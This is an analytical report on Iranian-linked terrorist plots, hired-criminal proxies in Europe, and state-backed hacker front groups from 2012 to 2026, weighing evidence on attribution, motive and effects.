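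Officials and newspapers reported other plots in 2012, listed below. None of them hurt anyone, and the public evidence for them is thinner.

| Month | Place | Alleged organiser | Reported target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Bulgaria | Hezbollah | Israeli skiers |
| January | Greece | Hezbollah | Israeli tourists |
| February | Singapore | Hezbollah and Iran | Israel's visiting defence minister |
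| March | Istanbul | Quds Force | Israeli diplomats |
| May | Johannesburg airport | Hezbollah | Israeli tourists |
| July | Sofia | Quds Force | A synagogue |

### Mombasa, Cyprus and Burgas

In June, Kenyan police arrested two Iranians, Ahmad Abolfathi Mohammad and Sayed Mansour Mousavi, who had entered the country a week earlier as tourists. Abolfathi led officers to 15 kilograms of RDX, a military explosive, buried at a golf course in Mombasa. Police said the men had scouted the Israeli embassy and the British High Commission. Levitt describes both as suspected Quds Force operatives and writes that they had apparently teamed up with al-Shabab, the Somali affiliate of al-Qaeda, to deflect attention from Iran.

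According to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Ahamad Abolfathi Mohammed & another v Republic* (2018), the charges concerned the explosive and an intention to harm golfers, and did not mention Israelis or an order from Tehran. Nobody had seen the men bury the bag, but a taxi driver had taken them to the area twice, a golfer had seen them near the spot, and Abolfathi had shown police where to dig. The men said they had come for a holiday and to look for business, and Abolfathi claimed that interrogators had drugged him and attached wires to his body.

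A Kenyan magistrate gave the Iranians life sentences in 2013, which the High Court cut to 15 years in 2016. The Court of Appeal then acquitted them because the circumstantial evidence was too weak (Nation, *Court frees Iranians jailed for terror plot*). In March 2019 the Supreme Court restored the 15-year sentences, with two judges dissenting. The majority reasoned that only the men who buried the explosive could have led police to it (Nairobi News). Iran recalled its ambassador in protest (The Star, 2019). Kenya sent the men home in September 2022, eight months before their sentences were due to end. The prisons service told journalists that President Uhuru Kenyatta had pardoned them along with more than 3,000 other prisoners (Kenyans.co.ke).

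On 7 July Cypriot police arrested Yaacoub in his hotel room. He had been noting the arrivals of Israeli flights and had earlier gathered information about hotels and a car park. He told police that he was "just collecting information about the Jews" and that he opposed attacks on civilians. Although no attack had taken place, a court convicted him in March 2013 of helping to plan attacks on Israeli tourists, ruling that he ought to have known what his surveillance was for.

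Eleven days after Hossam Yaakoub's arrest in Cyprus, a man carrying a bomb boarded or approached a bus of Israeli tourists at Burgas. The explosion killed him and six others and injured more than 35 people. Investigators later identified the bomber as Mohamad Hassan El-Husseini. He carried a fake Michigan driving licence with an address in Louisiana, but his two accomplices had travelled on genuine passports, one Australian and one Canadian. The accomplices entered Bulgaria through Poland and left through Romania.

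In September 2020 a Bulgarian court convicted the two men, Meliad Farah and Hassan El Hajj Hassan, as El-Husseini's accomplices and sentenced them to life imprisonment without parole, according to JURIST's *Bulgaria court sentences 2 to life imprisonment for 2012 bus bombing* (2020). Bulgaria's highest appeal court confirmed the sentences in 2023, as The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian supreme court confirms life sentences for Bourgas Airport terrorist attack* (2023) reported. Both trials took place without the defendants, who had fled to Lebanon. The Lebanese government rejected Bulgaria's extradition request, according to The Jerusalem Post.

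Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said he had no doubt that Hezbollah was responsible for the Burgas bombing, and an Israeli official told Levitt that nobody would have acted there without Nasrallah's approval. The evidence that Iran ordered the bombing is the alleged division of targets agreed in 2010, which also comes mostly from Israeli officials. A conviction for helping the bomber doesn't establish that Iran gave the order.

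### Revenge for the scientists or for Mughniyah

The captured leader of the network in Baku told investigators that the plots were meant to avenge Iran's scientists. This is the most direct evidence of that motive, but he was in custody when he said it, so it deserves some caution. The choice of targets also fits the motive. The Jerusalem Center argues that Tehran saw senior Israeli diplomats as equal in status to its scientists and wanted revenge in kind, though it quotes no Iranian official saying so. But the Quds Force's targets were wider than this theory suggests. American and Saudi officials believe that its agents shot dead a Saudi diplomat in Karachi in May 2011.

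A month before the attack in Delhi, a nearly identical magnetic bomb had killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan of the Natanz enrichment plant, and Levitt reads the resemblance as a deliberate message. But attackers in Iraq had used magnetic bombs against cars dozens of times in the previous year, and Iraqi forces found such devices in workshops run by militias that the Quds Force supported. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of a message than it first appears. The Quds Force may simply have used a weapon its people knew, though it could also have meant the choice as a message.

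Investigators traced preparations for the February bombings in Delhi and Tbilisi back to April 2011, so the plot can't have begun as a response to the killing of Ahmadi Roshan on 11 January 2012, 33 days before the attacks. By April 2011, Ali Mohammadi and Majid Shahriari were already dead and newspapers had linked Israel to the Stuxnet virus. Ahmadi Roshan's killing may still have sped up the plot. Majid Alavi, whom Levitt identifies as the head of Unit 400, reportedly arrived in Thailand eight days after the killing.

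Mughniyah's death is the main rival explanation. He died on 12 February 2008, and Levitt reports that Alavi ordered the attacks on diplomats carried out as close to the anniversary as possible. Yet Hezbollah seems not to have regarded tourists or junior embassy staff as adequate revenge. In 2011 Nasrallah told a Kuwaiti newspaper that Hezbollah could have killed Israeli tourists if it had wanted to, implying that it was waiting for a more important victim. The Jerusalem Center also finds the method uncharacteristic, because Hezbollah preferred large car bombs and the February attacks were small.

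The plots against diplomats look mostly like Quds Force retaliation for the attacks on the nuclear programme, though the date also suited Hezbollah. The Burgas bombing is less directly linked to the scientists' deaths. An American official told The New York Times that it was tit-for-tat for those deaths, while Levitt treats attacks on tourists as Hezbollah's contribution to a broader Iranian campaign. He says the campaign aimed to avenge Mughniyah, retaliate for attacks on the nuclear programme and convince Western governments that bombing Iran would bring terrorism worldwide.

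The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism proposed another motive, that Iran wanted to draw Israel into a war with its neighbours and distract attention from its nuclear work, but this seems less likely. Most of the February plots targeted a few people in a car, which was unlikely to start a war, and Nasrallah had reportedly refused since 2006 to approve attacks on Israel's northern border for fear of causing one.

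Iran claimed that Israel had staged the attacks in India and Georgia to turn world opinion against Iran, and after Burgas it dismissed Israel's accusations as politically motivated. The false-flag claim is hard to reconcile with the Bangkok evidence. Police found the same kind of bomb in the house the Iranians had rented, and a phone number linked the suspect Malaysia arrested to Irani, the suspect in Delhi.

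### What the campaign achieved

The Forward's *N.Y. Police Eye Iran in 9 Terror Plots* (2012) reported that by late July New York police had counted nine plots in 2012, while Israel's government had counted 20 attempts over the previous year. Only the Burgas attack killed its intended victims. Weisburd, an American analyst who had tracked Hezbollah online, offered several possible reasons for the poor results. The IRGC might have lost the skills of its founding generation, rivalries in Tehran might have sidelined its best people, or better policing might have made the work harder. He also wondered whether Iran's operatives had ever been that good, since many of their earlier successes came in countries where they could move freely. New York's analysts noted that crude plots were still dangerous, because an organisation willing to accept failure can try often.

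Israel already suspected Iran, and its prime minister had accused Iran and Hezbollah by 15 February. The governments of the countries where the attacks took place were far more cautious, and by July none had openly accused Tehran, according to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism. India, a major customer for Iranian oil, bought more of it. Iran's denials were unconvincing, but they helped these governments avoid a quarrel they didn't want. The Burgas attack had worse consequences for Hezbollah than for Iran, because the European Union put Hezbollah's military wing on its terrorist list in 2013.

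By USIP's count, no nuclear scientists were killed between Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012 and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. The earlier killings had come at intervals of ten, eight and six months, so a pause would first have become noticeable in the second half of 2012, soon after Burgas. That timing is consistent with Iran's retaliation having deterred Israel, but also with the nuclear diplomacy that USIP uses to mark the end of the first wave of covert attacks. Diplomacy seems the better explanation, because most of the retaliation had failed and the covert attacks resumed in 2018, the year the United States left the nuclear agreement. Any deterrent effect had certainly ended by the open war of June 2025.

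Hezbollah's external branch has since lost some of the men who led it in 2012. Mustafa Badreddine, who took it over with Talal Hamiyeh after Mughniyah's death, died in Syria in 2016, and Israel killed Nasrallah in Beirut in September 2024. Air strikes on Lebanon can't reach a recruit like Yaacoub, who had a European passport and a plausible business, but they can kill the instructor who gives him orders. Anyone Hezbollah trained for Europe before 2024 could still have been living there in 2026, though he would have needed someone in Lebanon to send him money and instructions.

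## Hired criminals as attackers in Europe and the United States

Hezbollah spent about five years preparing Hossam Yaacoub for his work in Cyprus. A hired criminal needs only a task and a fee, and nothing in his passport or police file connects him with Iran. But the sponsor hardly knows him, a drawback the Quds Force discovered in 2011.

In 2011 Mansour Arbabsiar, an Iranian-American who sold used cars, tried to hire someone to kill Adel al-Jubeir, Saudi Arabia's ambassador in Washington. He was working with the Quds Force, where his cousin was a senior official. The man he approached claimed to belong to a Mexican drug cartel but was an informant for American law enforcement. The plan was to bomb a popular Washington restaurant, and two transfers from a foreign bank delivered tens of thousands of dollars towards the fee. Arbabsiar telephoned his handler, Gholam Shakuri, while investigators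 listened, and Shakuri told him to go ahead quickly. Arbabsiar pleaded guilty in 2012. Iran denied any part in the plot.

Hiring a stranger gave Iran less cover in this case than using a trained agent would have. Nobody in Tehran could check who the supposed cartel member was, the payment left a bank record, and the phone call tied the order to a named officer. The motive is still unclear. One theory is that Iran was retaliating for Saudi Arabia's help in suppressing protests in Bahrain that spring, not for the attacks on its nuclear programme.

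### After the Paris bomb plot

Iran went on using its own officials in Europe. In the summer of 2018 police foiled a plan to bomb a rally near Paris held by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political wing of the MEK. Assadollah Assadi, a diplomat at Iran's embassy in Vienna whom prosecutors linked to the MOIS, organised the plot and brought the explosive from Iran on a passenger flight. A Belgian court convicted him and three Iranian-Belgian accomplices in February 2021. A diplomat's arrest is especially damaging to a sponsor that wants deniability, because his accreditation identifies the state he works for.

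Levitt (2024), in *Iranian External Operations in Europe*, argues that this case pushed the IRGC and the MOIS towards using criminals. His dataset contains 218 Iranian plots worldwide from 1979 to 2024, covering killings, abductions, intimidation and surveillance. Of these, 102 took place in Europe, 54 of them between 2021 and 2024, and criminals took part in 16 of those 54. An earlier version, which ended in 2021, had only seven plots involving criminals among 98 worldwide.

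Criminals took part in seven of the ten recent Iranian plots against Israelis in Europe and four of the seven against Jews, but only six of the 34 against Iranian dissidents. The numbers are small, and Levitt does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that an Iranian agent can approach an exile without standing out, while guards at an Israeli embassy are watching for Iranian agents.

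The timing fits Levitt's explanation but does not prove it. Iran had hired a gang in Baku by early 2012, so it already had the idea before Assadi's arrest, and the killing of Soleimani in January 2020 gave it a new reason to plan attacks. The French domestic intelligence service agrees that the method changed, and said publicly in 2024 that Iran's services now turn to people from criminal circles more systematically.

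### From the officer to the recruit

Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, a security research group, described the usual chain of command in Arab News' *Has Iran built a shadow proxy network inside the West?* An officer of the Quds Force or the MOIS orders an operation. Handlers or a criminal network turn the order into a plan, and recruits in Europe carry it out. The recruits are typically contacted online while the handlers stay in the Middle East. She warned against assuming that a clumsy attack had nobody directing it.

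The officer often reaches the gangs through a broker, a criminal who has fled to Iran. The best-known is Naji Sharifi Zindashti, whom the US Treasury calls a narcotics trafficker. The Treasury says Iranian security forces protect his drug business and his network kills and kidnaps the government's critics in return. The network works for the MOIS and has targeted dissidents in Turkey, Sweden, Britain, Canada and the United States, according to Long War Journal's *US, UK, EU allies condemn Iranian terror plots* (2025). Levitt cites a similar case from the German magazine Der Spiegel. Western intelligence believes Iran lets Ümit B., a trafficker from the Lyon area, hide there from European police so long as he helps plan attacks on Jews and Israelis.

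This arrangement suits Iran because shelter costs little and, unlike the transfers to Arbabsiar, leaves no bank record. The broker already knows whom to hire and has a strong reason to obey, since Iran could stop protecting him.

The next level below the broker is a gang, and two Swedish gangs, Foxtrot and Rumba, recur in the European cases. In January 2024 an unexploded grenade was found in the grounds of Israel's embassy in Stockholm, and Swedish and Israeli intelligence later attributed the attack to Foxtrot, acting for Iran. That May a Foxtrot member threw two airsoft grenades, made for a shooting game, at the embassy in Brussels. After shots were fired outside the Stockholm embassy, police detained a 14-year-old with ties to Rumba. In Germany, Levitt writes, the IRGC hired Ramin Yektaparast, a fugitive boss of the Hells Angels motorcycle gang, to organise attacks on synagogues in Bochum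 and Essen.

The recruit at the end of the chain may earn very little. A French criminal admitted taking €1,000 to photograph a target's home in Munich. According to The National, Laurence Taylor, the head of counter-terrorism policing in Britain, told a conference in November 2026 that many recruits don't know they are working for a foreign state, and that someone offered £500 may take the job without asking why. Such a recruit can confess everything he knows without implicating Iran. Detectives have to trace the person who paid him, then whoever paid that person, and the trail usually leaves Europe at some point.

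An alleged plot in Greece and North Macedonia departed from this pattern. Greek authorities received a tip in March 2026 and investigated it with North Macedonian authorities and, reportedly, the Mossad. Michalopoulos reports in *Greece, North Macedonia Uncover Iran-Led Terror Network* that police have arrested four people in North Macedonia and one in Greece, and are looking for a sixth. Investigators identify an Iranian, Edris Jahangiri Mavaneh, as the organiser, and Zindashti reportedly helped to find recruits. The target was either an executive of an Israeli company or Iranian dissidents abroad.

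Three of the suspects had reportedly travelled to Iran and a Gulf country to meet a coordinator and get instructions. If so, they knew whom they were working for, and their journeys left the kind of records that hiring locals is supposed to avoid. A regional intelligence officer doubted that Iran's state intelligence services had coordinated the operation and suggested the IRGC instead. That is hard to reconcile with Zindashti's reported role, because his network's known ties are to the MOIS. The officer also claimed that Iran had run no such operations in Europe before the war, which Levitt's 54 cases contradict. Iran's embassy in Athens called the allegations "completely unfounded" and blamed an Israeli campaign to discredit Iran.

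### The attacks claimed by HAYI

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Iran war began, a bomb damaged a synagogue in Liège, Belgium. The same day, a previously unknown group announced that it was starting operations against American and Israeli interests around the world. It called itself Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya (HAYI), roughly the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right. Over the next two weeks it claimed attacks on a synagogue in Rotterdam, a Jewish school and a commercial centre in Amsterdam, and the ambulances of a Jewish volunteer service in London, where arsonists burned four vehicles on 23 March. These attacks injured nobody.

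The wave continued into April and included arson at another synagogue and at Iran International, a London television station that opposes Iran's government. The US Justice Department counts 18 attacks in Europe that HAYI claimed that spring, seven of them in Britain, according to LBC's *Three Iran-backed agents charged in US over RAF Fairford*.

Some of these claims were probably false. Lanchès (2026), in *Hybrid Threat Signals*, used videos of five attacks to confirm their locations. But he found that footage of a supposed attack in Greece on 11 March seemed to show an explosion at a block of flats in Rotterdam eight days earlier, and Greek authorities knew of no such attack. He also found no public evidence of the attacks that HAYI claimed in Paris and in the Dutch city of Haarlem. If the American total of 18 includes any of these three, the number of real attacks was smaller.

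The claims still caused some of the fear that an attack would. In April HAYI said in a video that it had sent drones with radioactive material to Israel's embassy in London. The claim was invented and took only a camera and an internet connection to make, but Jewish Londoners still had to wonder whether it was true.

The most serious attack is also the hardest to classify. In late April a man stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, in north London, and nearly killed one of them. American prosecutors list it among the attacks carried out in HAYI's name. EICTP, a research institute in Vienna, notes that investigators at first saw no reliable evidence of direct Iranian involvement. The suspect's trial is due in 2027. The attacker might have been hired, a sympathiser, or a man with no connection to HAYI whose crime the group found useful.

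The case for an Iranian link started with the videos. Lanchès traced them to the same four Arabic-language Telegram channels, two of which have ties to Iraqi militias that Iran supports. The channels reported the attacks within minutes, in the middle of the night. The first message about the Amsterdam school appeared at 03:44, and the explosion reportedly took place at around 03:45. Evidently, someone who knew about the attacks beforehand or immediately afterwards was informing the channels.

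HAYI did not look like an experienced terrorist organisation. Its logo misspelled the Arabic word for "Islamic", and its attackers struck at night, when they were unlikely to kill anyone. The suspects in the Rotterdam attack were five youths aged 17 to 19 from the Dutch city of Tilburg. Lanchès concluded in March that the evidence strongly suggested Iranian backing but did not prove it, and that Iranian intelligence officers had probably not carried out the attacks themselves. The Ukrainian news site Європейська правда reported in *Звіт* (2026) that four defendants pleaded guilty in late August to burning the ambulances in London, but their pleas do not establish who wanted the attack carried out.

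American prosecutors say HAYI is a front name for groups including Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi militia that Iran backs. In May they charged Mohammad Baqer Saad Dawood al-Saadi, who has Iranian and Iraqi citizenship, with helping to plan and promote about 18 attacks in Europe and with trying to bomb a synagogue in New York. They describe him as a longtime operative of the IRGC and Kata'ib Hizballah. In November they added two defendants, an Iranian, Mohsen Mohajeri, and an Iraqi, Mohammad Ali al-Hassani. The allegations are unproven. Al-Saadi is awaiting trial, and the other two were in Iran in September.

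If the charges are true, the militia turned an order into a plan and found people to carry it out, as Zindashti does for the MOIS. Iran would then have combined its two kinds of proxy, the armed groups it built up over decades in the Middle East and strangers in Europe who work for cash.

### RAF Fairford

RAF Fairford is a British air base in Gloucestershire from which American bombers flew missions against Iran. On 27 September 2026 counter-terrorism officers stopped three vans near its perimeter. They found petrol but no explosives. Police arrested seven people and released them on bail. In October prosecutors charged two British men over an alleged conspiracy to attack the base.

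The American indictment gives the fullest account of the alleged plot. According to prosecutors, al-Hassani paid people in Britain to watch the base, buy vans and fuel, and disguise the vehicles as those of ordinary businesses, and he was in frequent contact with the drivers that morning. Al-Saadi was in a New York jail by then, but prosecutors allege that he kept in touch with the other two through coded phone calls to his mother and sister in Iraq, in which "work" meant terrorism. On 24 September, three days before the arrests, he allegedly told his family to give al-Hassani money "so we can do it", according to Hindustan Times' *US charges 3 alleged Iran operatives for targeting RAF Fairford in UK*.

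The British government was slow to accuse Iran. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting at first said it would be "very unwise" to speculate about motives. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later said that Iran's security apparatus was "almost certainly" behind the threat, but gave no details of the evidence. Iran's embassy in London condemned "unfounded and malicious speculations", and Tehran still denies involvement. The intended method is also uncertain, as ECFR described a possible drone attack, while American prosecutors describe vans full of fuel.

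After the arrests, the United States withdrew its B-1B bombers from Fairford. According to an account of a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, these were the only American heavy bombers pre-positioned in Europe. The IISS thinks Russian and Iranian officials will almost certainly have noticed how much a cheap operation achieved.

The withdrawal may be the most useful result Iran has got from hired attackers, even though the police stopped them. But the vans were not the only reason for it. The Pentagon also cited a new, unspecified threat, and the United States moved aircraft out of a second British base. Bombers can fly from elsewhere, so Iran would have gained time and inconvenienced its enemy, but not stopped the raids.

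Fairford is also a clearer case of retaliation than most of the others. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had warned that British bases supporting American strikes could become targets, and the bombers there had taken part in the war, while the ambulance service and the synagogues had not.

### What the IISS counted

The IISS published its study on 26 November 2026. The fullest account of the study's method is in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The researchers collected about 80 Iranian operations in Europe between January 2022 and September 2026 from public sources, including ACLED, a project that records political violence. They compared their list with the Washington Institute's database, which is built on Levitt's work. They kept a case only if they judged Iranian involvement at least a "realistic possibility", and they discarded hundreds of incidents for lack of evidence.

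They found about one operation every six weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and one a month from then until the war began on 28 February 2026. After that the average rose to about four a month, but 24 of the 32 incidents since the war began fell in March and April. The other eight took place over the following five months, at between one and two a month, which is close to the rate before the war. The April ceasefire and police action against criminal networks probably both contributed to the fall.

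The targets and methods changed as well.

| Share of Iranian operations in Europe | Before 28 February 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Against Jewish communities | 21% | 57% |
| Against individuals, such as dissidents and journalists | 50% | 13% |
| Against Israeli government sites | 13% | 3% |
| Using fire or explosives, against any target | 17% | 60% |

Iran does not seem to have lost interest in dissidents. The shares in the second row imply roughly 24 operations against individuals in the 50 months before the war and four in the seven months after it began, or about one every two months in both periods. The IISS likewise concluded that Iran was running two campaigns at once, a steady one against its critics and a new one that began with the war. The researchers pointed out that a synagogue is much easier to find than a particular journalist. After April the attackers also targeted American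 businesses, including financial institutions in Paris and Amsterdam.

Britain accounts for 35 per cent of the operations since 2022, or about 28. By October 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had reported more than 40 Iranian-backed plots since January 2022. The two counts may define a plot differently, but the gap suggests that many plots never become public. The IISS acknowledges that countries differ in how readily they accuse Iran, so Britain's high share may partly reflect its government's greater willingness to do so. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that operations linked to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in 12 months, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Звіт* (2026).

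Hired criminals were only some of the people arrested. The IISS sorts the perpetrators into Iranians and dual nationals, citizens of third countries such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, and locals with no known tie to Iran. The Washington Institute recorded 27 Iranian plots in the United States in five years, according to Vision of Humanity's *How the Iran conflict could drive a new wave of terrorism*. In 2024, US prosecutors accused a Pakistani man of trying to recruit criminals to kill American officials.

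### Russia's saboteurs and the arrest gap

Russia has used paid strangers in Europe on a larger scale. Lanchès cites a count of 151 physical attacks or attempts linked to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Researchers call the people who carry them out "disposable agents". They are ordinary residents who set a fire or damage a railway for money, often after someone approaches them online. About a fifth of those identified were under 21. Many come from Eastern European countries with linguistic or historical ties to Russia, according to the IISS. The Soufan Center (2026) argued in May that Iran was copying methods that Russia had refined, including recruiting foreign nationals in France.

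Police made arrests in 58 per cent of the Iranian operations that the IISS counted, but in only 25 per cent of comparable Russian ones. The institute's main explanation is that Russia relies on individuals and small cells, while Iran uses larger networks that are easier to detect. Police may find the names of a gang member's friends and boss on his phone, but only a stranger's username on a lone recruit's.

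Network size probably doesn't fully explain why the Iranian arrest rate is higher than the Russian one. Only about 12 per cent of the Iranian cases involved five or more arrests, and without those cases the Iranian rate would still be about twice the Russian one. The kind of operation may also matter, because police often learn of a plan to kill a journalist in time to stop it by arresting someone, but they learn of a warehouse fire after it has started.

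Part of the gap could also come from how researchers count operations. Suppose two sponsors each carry out 120 operations, and police make arrests in 30 of each sponsor's cases. If researchers link all 120 operations to the first sponsor, its arrest rate is 25 per cent. For the second sponsor, they identify all 30 solved cases, using evidence from suspects' phones and confessions, but only 22 of the unsolved ones. Its arrest rate is then 58 per cent, although the police did equally well against both. The real figures may differ, but the IISS did discard hundreds of incidents that it could not tie to Iran, and an arrest makes such a tie easier to find. HAYI's videos would have reduced the problem in 2026, because they pointed to Iran whether or not the police caught anyone.

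Even if 58 per cent is the true arrest rate, the arrests would hurt Iran less than that figure suggests, because most of the people in custody are recruits whose handlers live in Iran or a third country. Al-Saadi is the exception, and if the charges are right, he kept working from jail. Losing a man hired for £500 matters little to a sponsor unless his arrest leads to someone harder to replace.

The IISS expects Iran to consider the Russian approach, perhaps by recruiting from communities with which it has cultural ties. This would probably lead to fewer arrests, but lone amateurs are less able than an armed gang to kill a guarded target. The IISS found no case of Iran and Russia working together but considered it a realistic possibility. In November 2024 Norway charged a guard at the American embassy in Oslo with passing information to both countries, but it is unclear whether either country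 knew of his dealings with the other. Sharing brokers would make each sponsor harder to identify, but one arrest could expose both.

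## Hacker front groups and Iran's cyber reply to Stuxnet

Hackers were using front names long before HAYI claimed its first attack in Europe. A state unit, or a company working for it, breaks into a network and claims the attack while posing as independent activists, and the state denies involvement. The method suits cyberattacks because the attacker never enters the target country, so the police there have no recruit to arrest. A new front group needs only a name, a logo and a channel on a messaging service.

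### Invented groups, contractors and volunteers

Some of these groups consist entirely of state officers. French agencies say that Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit in the IRGC's cyber command, has posed as CyberAv3ngers, Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul and Cyber Isnaad Front, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*. The unit creates new names as it needs them. *APT IRAN Group*, a profile by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, reports traces of that group from late 2025 but dates its launch as a brand to 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The US cyber defence agency lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers, according to The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026).

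Real contractors may also invent front groups. In 2024, US and Israeli agencies accused the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad of running at least seven false activist groups, along with a "Cyber Court" website that promoted them. The Hacker News' *Inside Iran's Cyber Playbook* (2024) describes how the company also set up two sham web hosting resellers. These rented servers in Europe for the company's own hackers, so an investigator tracing an attack would first reach what looked like an ordinary business.

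Governments disagree on what Emennet Pasargad is. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) called it a private company when the European Union sanctioned it in March 2026. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises*, drawing on the French investigation, lists the name as an alias of Shahid Shoostari, another IRGC hacking unit.

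Real volunteers attack because they support a cause. *Plausible Deniability in Cyberspace* (2025), a study by the security company CYFIRMA, describes a cycle that needs no government orders. A new sanction or arms delivery angers sympathisers, who call for revenge and circulate targets on their channels. Volunteers briefly knock websites offline, boast about it, and go quiet until the next provocation. The state helps only by not arresting them. CYFIRMA's main evidence is that such attacks surge at moments of political tension, but government officers posing as volunteers would react to the same news, so timing can't distinguish the two.

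The June 2025 war probably involved both state hackers and volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Iran Hackers Aligned Cyber with Kinetic War Aims* reports that researchers at the security company SecurityScorecard went through 250,000 Telegram messages and found state hackers, proxies and looser volunteer groups working side by side, including a Tunisian group that also sold software flaws. For the 2026 war, Dataminr, which sells threat alerts, tied nearly all the supposed activists to the Iranian state and judged that they achieved little apart from a few notable successes.

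### Saudi Aramco and the American banks

In April 2012 a data-wiping attack hit Iran's oil ministry, which cut its main export terminal off from the internet as a precaution. In June the Washington Post, citing US and Western officials, reported that Israel had carried out the attack alone and surprised the Americans. Stuxnet had come to light two years earlier, so Iran had now suffered destructive cyberattacks on both its nuclear plants and its oil industry.

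On 15 August 2012 a virus called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. It overwrote files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. The company took about ten days to restore its main network, but oil production continued because it ran on separate systems. Aramco did not publicly state the cost. An unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed the attack online and said it was punishing Saudi Arabia for its conduct in countries such as Syria and Bahrain. Iran denied involvement.

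The attackers who targeted American banks instead flooded the banks' websites with so much traffic that customers couldn't log in, but they didn't steal any money. According to the indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in March 2016, the attacks began in December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012 and lasted until mid-2013. They hit 46 companies, mostly banks, on at least 176 days, locked out hundreds of thousands of customers and cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

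A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, after the armed wing of Hamas, claimed the attacks from September 2012. It said it was protesting against an anti-Muslim film on YouTube, but the attacks had started nine months earlier, so the film can't have prompted the first of them.

The indictment charged seven Iranians employed by two companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, which prosecutors said worked for the Iranian government, including the IRGC. Members of two hacker groups had founded Mersad, and one defendant allegedly earned credit towards his military service by hacking. If this is true, the campaign combined different types of proxy, with former amateurs attacking as paid contractors under an invented name. None of the seven has stood trial, and Iran rejected the charges.

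The best evidence of motive is a briefing paper that staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, wrote in April 2013 and that The Intercept published in 2015. They wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. Knowledge alone doesn't show that the officials ordered the attacks, but the later indictment strengthened the case for state direction by alleging that the defendants did work for the IRGC.

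The NSA staff were more guarded about Aramco. They called the attack Iranian and noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar one that April. They took this as a sign that Iran learned from others, which does not explain its motive. Retaliation for the April attack is still a natural reading, since both attacks wiped data in the oil industry. But Aramco had not attacked anyone, and Iran had a separate grievance because Saudi Arabia was offering to pump more oil while Western sanctions squeezed Iran's exports. Sanctions could also explain the bank attacks, because Washington was cutting Iran off from international banking at the time.

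### Predatory Sparrow

Iran has suffered the same treatment. A group with the Persian name Gonjeshke Darande, or Predatory Sparrow, presents itself as a band of Iranian dissidents and has claimed several of the most damaging cyberattacks on the country:

- October 2021: the payment system for subsidised fuel failed, stopping sales at most of the country's roughly 4,300 petrol stations.
- June 2022: the group attacked three steel companies and published video of molten metal spilling across the floor of a plant. It said it had taken care not to hurt anyone.
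- December 2023: about 70 per cent of petrol stations stopped working, by the oil minister's count.
- June 2025: during the 12-day war the group said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, which it accused of financing the IRGC. A day later it took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and moved it to accounts that nobody can open.

The hackers destroyed the $90 million rather than keeping it, which suggests a political motive, though that fits a dissident group as well as a foreign state. The steel attack took enough skill and patience that unaided amateurs are unlikely to have carried it out.

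Public evidence of an Israeli role comes mostly from leaks. Unnamed American defence officials told The New York Times that Israel was behind the 2021 fuel attack. After the steel attack, Israeli journalists hinted so heavily at Israeli involvement that the defence minister, Benny Gantz, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. Check Point, an Israeli security company, found that the steel attack's code resembled the code in the 2021 railway hack, which researchers had linked to the opposition group Indra. Predatory Sparrow could therefore be an Israeli invention, an exile group that Israel helps, or a mix of the two. Israel has not acknowledged any involvement.

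Days after the 2021 fuel attack, Iran's civil defence chief, Gholamreza Jalali, said that forensic evidence was lacking but that he believed Israel, the United States and their agents were responsible.

### Water and power in 2026

AFP's *'Digital fog of war' around Iranian cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in the first two weeks of the 2026 war, a group called Handala claimed to have attacked two American companies and then to have stolen 50,000 emails from an Israeli researcher. The security company Tenable, in *Operation Epic Fury*, listed Handala and the revived Altoufan Team among the groups tied to Iranian state bodies such as the IRGC and the MOIS. The US and Israeli agencies had said that Al-Toufan was one of the names Emennet Pasargad used.

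The attacks on physical equipment mattered more. In April six US agencies, including the FBI and CISA, warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that hackers with Iranian ties were disrupting industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, in sectors including water and energy. An updated version mentioned similar earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers, which the FBI and CISA identify with Shahid Kaveh. In late 2023 that group put pro-Palestinian messages on the screens of Israeli-made controllers at American water plants.

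Between 26 and 28 July 2026, water plants across the United States began to fail. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, workers had to run a failed pump by hand. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water. At least 12 states reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, 2026). Rob Lee, who runs the industrial-security company Dragos, told WXXI News that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering physical effects at once (*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, called the attacks Iranian and months in the making, but as of 9 November the US government had not officially blamed anyone.

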